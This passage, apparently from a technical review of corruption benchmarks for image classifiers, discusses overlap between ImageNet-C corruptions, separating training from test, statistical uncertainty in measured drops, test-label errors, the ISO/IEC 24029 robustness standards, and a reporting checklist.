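Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure such duplication by checking whether training on one corruption helps with another. They train three copies of a network: s on clean images only, m₁ with corruption 1 added to half of the images, and m₂ with corruption 2. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of clean accuracy that a network retains under each corruption, the overlap is the average of

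[R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)] / [R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)] and [R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)] / [R₁(m₁) − R₁(s)],

or zero if that average is negative. The first ratio compares how much training on corruption 1 helps against corruption 2 with how much training on corruption 2 itself helps.

For example, suppose the ordinary network retains 50% under motion blur and 40% under defocus blur. Training on motion blur raises these to 90% and 70%, and training on defocus blur raises them to 80% and 90%. Under defocus blur, training on motion blur therefore gains 30 points and training on defocus blur gains 50, a ratio of 0.6. Under motion blur, the corresponding ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The overlap is the average of the two ratios, about 0.68, compared with 1 for identical corruptions.

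Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, overlapped strongly. They then compared corruption errors (lower is better) on the eight corruptions that overlapped most, on the other seven, and on two masks that didn't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One mask covers the edge of the picture and the other a square inside it.

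| ResNet-50 training | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven types | Masked edge | Masked square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Altered textures | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Learned noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four special methods improved more on the first group. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, which the developers of three of the methods used to judge their progress. But the ordinary network also did worse on that group, which left more room for improvement, and training on learned noise directly targets part of that group.

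The weight given to each group of types can decide which method ranks first. Over all 15 types, learned noise averages 63.7 and AugMix 65.5, where lower is better. AugMix would rank first if the first group made up less than a third of the average instead of just over half.

DeepAugment, another method of altering training images, has the best score on both parts of ImageNet-C and the worst on both masks. Its poor scores on the masks could partly come from lower accuracy on clean images, which corruption error doesn't correct for. Even so, a good average on ImageNet-C is no evidence that a network can cope with a partly covered lens.

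Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. This prevents double counting, but it treats every corruption as equally important. For a camera that often shakes and rarely faces changing light, blur should count for more than changes in brightness. Overlap is most useful for finding duplicates, and each remaining corruption should then be weighted by how often it occurs in use.

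### Separation from training

Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that researchers who train on ImageNet-C's corruptions will overestimate robustness, and ask them to disclose any such training. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. But uniform noise resembles the Gaussian noise in the test, so training on it can still prepare a network for part of the benchmark.

When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, its average accuracy over all 15 corruption types rose by about 10 points, and roughly three quarters of that gain came from the three types of noise. Researchers should therefore also report an average that excludes corruptions resembling the training data.

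A method can also adapt to the test corruptions without training on them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score shifted under their ten corruptions, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the last layer on clean images. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered accuracy, so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer concepts.

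They had chosen the concepts using the same corruptions as in the test, but on different pictures. To check whether this mattered, they chose the concepts again with one corruption left out and got comparable results. This check is weaker than it looks because some of the corruptions are very similar. Salt-and-pepper noise and random dead pixels, for example, affect the same share of pixels at each severity. Leaving out a whole group of similar corruptions would be a stricter test.

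The clean test pictures should also not be used to choose which version of a model to keep. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier three times and kept the version with the best accuracy on those pictures. This makes the clean score slightly too high and can make the loss under noise look larger than it is.

Keeping the types of damage used in the test out of the training data is hardest for models trained on pictures from the web, many of which are already blurred, grainy or compressed. A high score is still useful, but it doesn't show that these models can handle unfamiliar damage.

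### Chance

A test uses a sample of all the items it could have used, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this random difference. For accuracy A on n independent items, it is

√(A(1 − A)/n).

Saxena and colleagues used 869 MMBench questions, on which their models were about 88% accurate without corruption. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.88 × 0.12/869), or 1.1 percentage points. If the clean and noisy scores came from two separate sets of 869 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a one-point drop would be weak evidence that noise had reduced accuracy.

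Asking the same questions with clean and noisy pictures gives a more precise comparison, because questions with the same result both times cancel out. Only the changes matter. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

drop = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

The same drop can therefore be fairly good evidence or almost none.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | Standard error | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
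|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points | about 4% |
| 40 | 31 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | about 34% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that noise has no overall effect, so a change in either direction is equally likely. Readers need both counts to make this calculation and can't get them from the drop alone.

Random noise adds a second source of chance. One draw of the noise may hide the detail needed to answer a question, while another leaves it visible. Saxena and colleagues used one fixed draw for each picture and severity. This makes the result repeatable, but a different draw or a different sample of questions could still have given a different result. The fixed draws therefore do not establish their claim that, when a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one, this reflects "true model behavior rather than sampling variance".

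Repeating the test with K independent draws per item reduces this part of the error. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets item i right under noise. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

(1/n) × [variance of pᵢ between items + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K].

Suppose that under noise a model always gets 50% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and has a 75% chance of success on each of the rest. Its expected accuracy is 80%. With 869 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with one noise draw per question and 1.0 with ten. Further draws barely reduce it, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

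Testing many settings also produces false alarms. Saxena and colleagues ran nine models on 133 settings, which gives 1,197 comparisons per set of questions. Even if none of the changes had any effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 60 comparisons. The largest drop among many settings tends to be an overestimate too, because it is partly due to luck. Repeating the worst few settings with new draws and new questions would correct for this.

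Every model should be tested on the same noisy inputs, and the safest way to ensure this is to save those inputs as files. Zhang and colleagues found that fixing the usual random seeds wasn't enough, because their masks also depended on a number that Python changes each time it starts. Comparing training methods also requires training several networks per method, because two runs with identical settings can produce networks that differ in robustness.

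### Wrong test labels

Wrong labels in the test set distort the score even if the training labels are perfect. Suppose that a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong, that the errors fall equally on all the wrong classes, and that they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. A correct answer counts as correct if the label is right. A wrong answer counts as correct if the label happens to be wrong in the same way. With K classes and true accuracy A,

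observed accuracy = A(1 − ε) + (1 − A) × ε/(K − 1).

If 6% of the labels in a ten-class test set are wrong and the errors are symmetric, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% appears as a fall from 84.7% to 66.0%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 18.7, but the performance drop rate hardly changes (22.2% against 22.0%). Symmetric errors also leave the ranking of models unchanged, apart from chance variation, as long as the labels still carry some information.

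Real errors can break these rules. Larson and Leach checked scanned documents and found that a model can learn to repeat the mistakes in the labels.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined how such errors affect rankings. They used trained networks to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then had five people check each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average, with 0.15% in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.8% in ImageNet.

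Correcting or removing the wrong labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers largely unchanged. But their ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which the checkers agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

The mislabelled images make up 2.9% of the test set once the images without an agreed label are removed. To imitate a test set with more errors, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy when the mislabelled share reached 9%. For the two models to be level at that share, ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others. Northcutt and colleagues expect label errors to be more common in many datasets collected for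 specific applications than in these benchmarks.

They also suggest that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more closely. The way the images were selected may explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag suspect ImageNet labels and propose alternatives, which could favour similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. Their advice to consider smaller models when labels are noisy should therefore be tested on images selected without relying on any one network.

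The checkers also missed many errors. When experts reviewed a sample of images that the network had not flagged, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which puts ImageNet's total near 20%. Most of these additional cases were images that fit two labels. The total is about 6% if it includes only images with one clearly better label.

A noise test can overstate the loss of accuracy if the model has learned to reproduce errors in the test labels. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong, and the model reproduces 80% of these errors on clean pictures but only 30% on noisy ones. This alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the measured drop, although the model has lost nothing of value on those pictures. Experimenters can estimate the share of wrong labels by checking a random sample, and 500 items are enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. Checking only the items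 that one model got wrong would favour that model, because the corrections could only raise its score.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The 24029 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers the robustness of neural networks. In the first part, an overview, ISO/IEC (2021) recommends writing a test protocol in advance and using a suitable statistical test to decide whether a network is robust enough. The second part covers formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property (ISO/IEC, 2023).

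The third part, which covers statistical tests, is a draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment. ISO/IEC members finished voting on it in April 2026. Under the draft, developers must describe where the system will be used and which disturbances it is likely to meet. They must set a limit for the acceptable drop before the test, and justify it. They should measure each disturbance separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations, which most of the benchmarks described here leave out. The test data should be independent of the training data as far as is practical. Regular checks continue after the system goes into use.

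The draft sets no numerical limits, since these depend on the task. It also counts a system as robust if the measured drop is below the limit, without allowing for chance variation in the measurement. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the measured drop is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.5. The system passes, but the true drop could easily be above 2. Applying the statistical test from the first part would fix this, for example by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the limit.

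### Reporting checklist

A report on a noise test should give:

- the formula and settings for each corruption, and whether the experimenters fixed them before seeing any results
- clean and noisy scores for every corruption and level, with the weights behind any average
- any training data or image changes that resemble the test corruptions, and the average without those corruptions
- the numbers of test items, noise draws, training runs and settings tried
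- how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, or a confidence interval for the drop
- the estimated share of wrong test labels, and how the experimenters chose which labels to check
- the largest acceptable drop, if the test is meant to approve a system for use, and the reason for that limit
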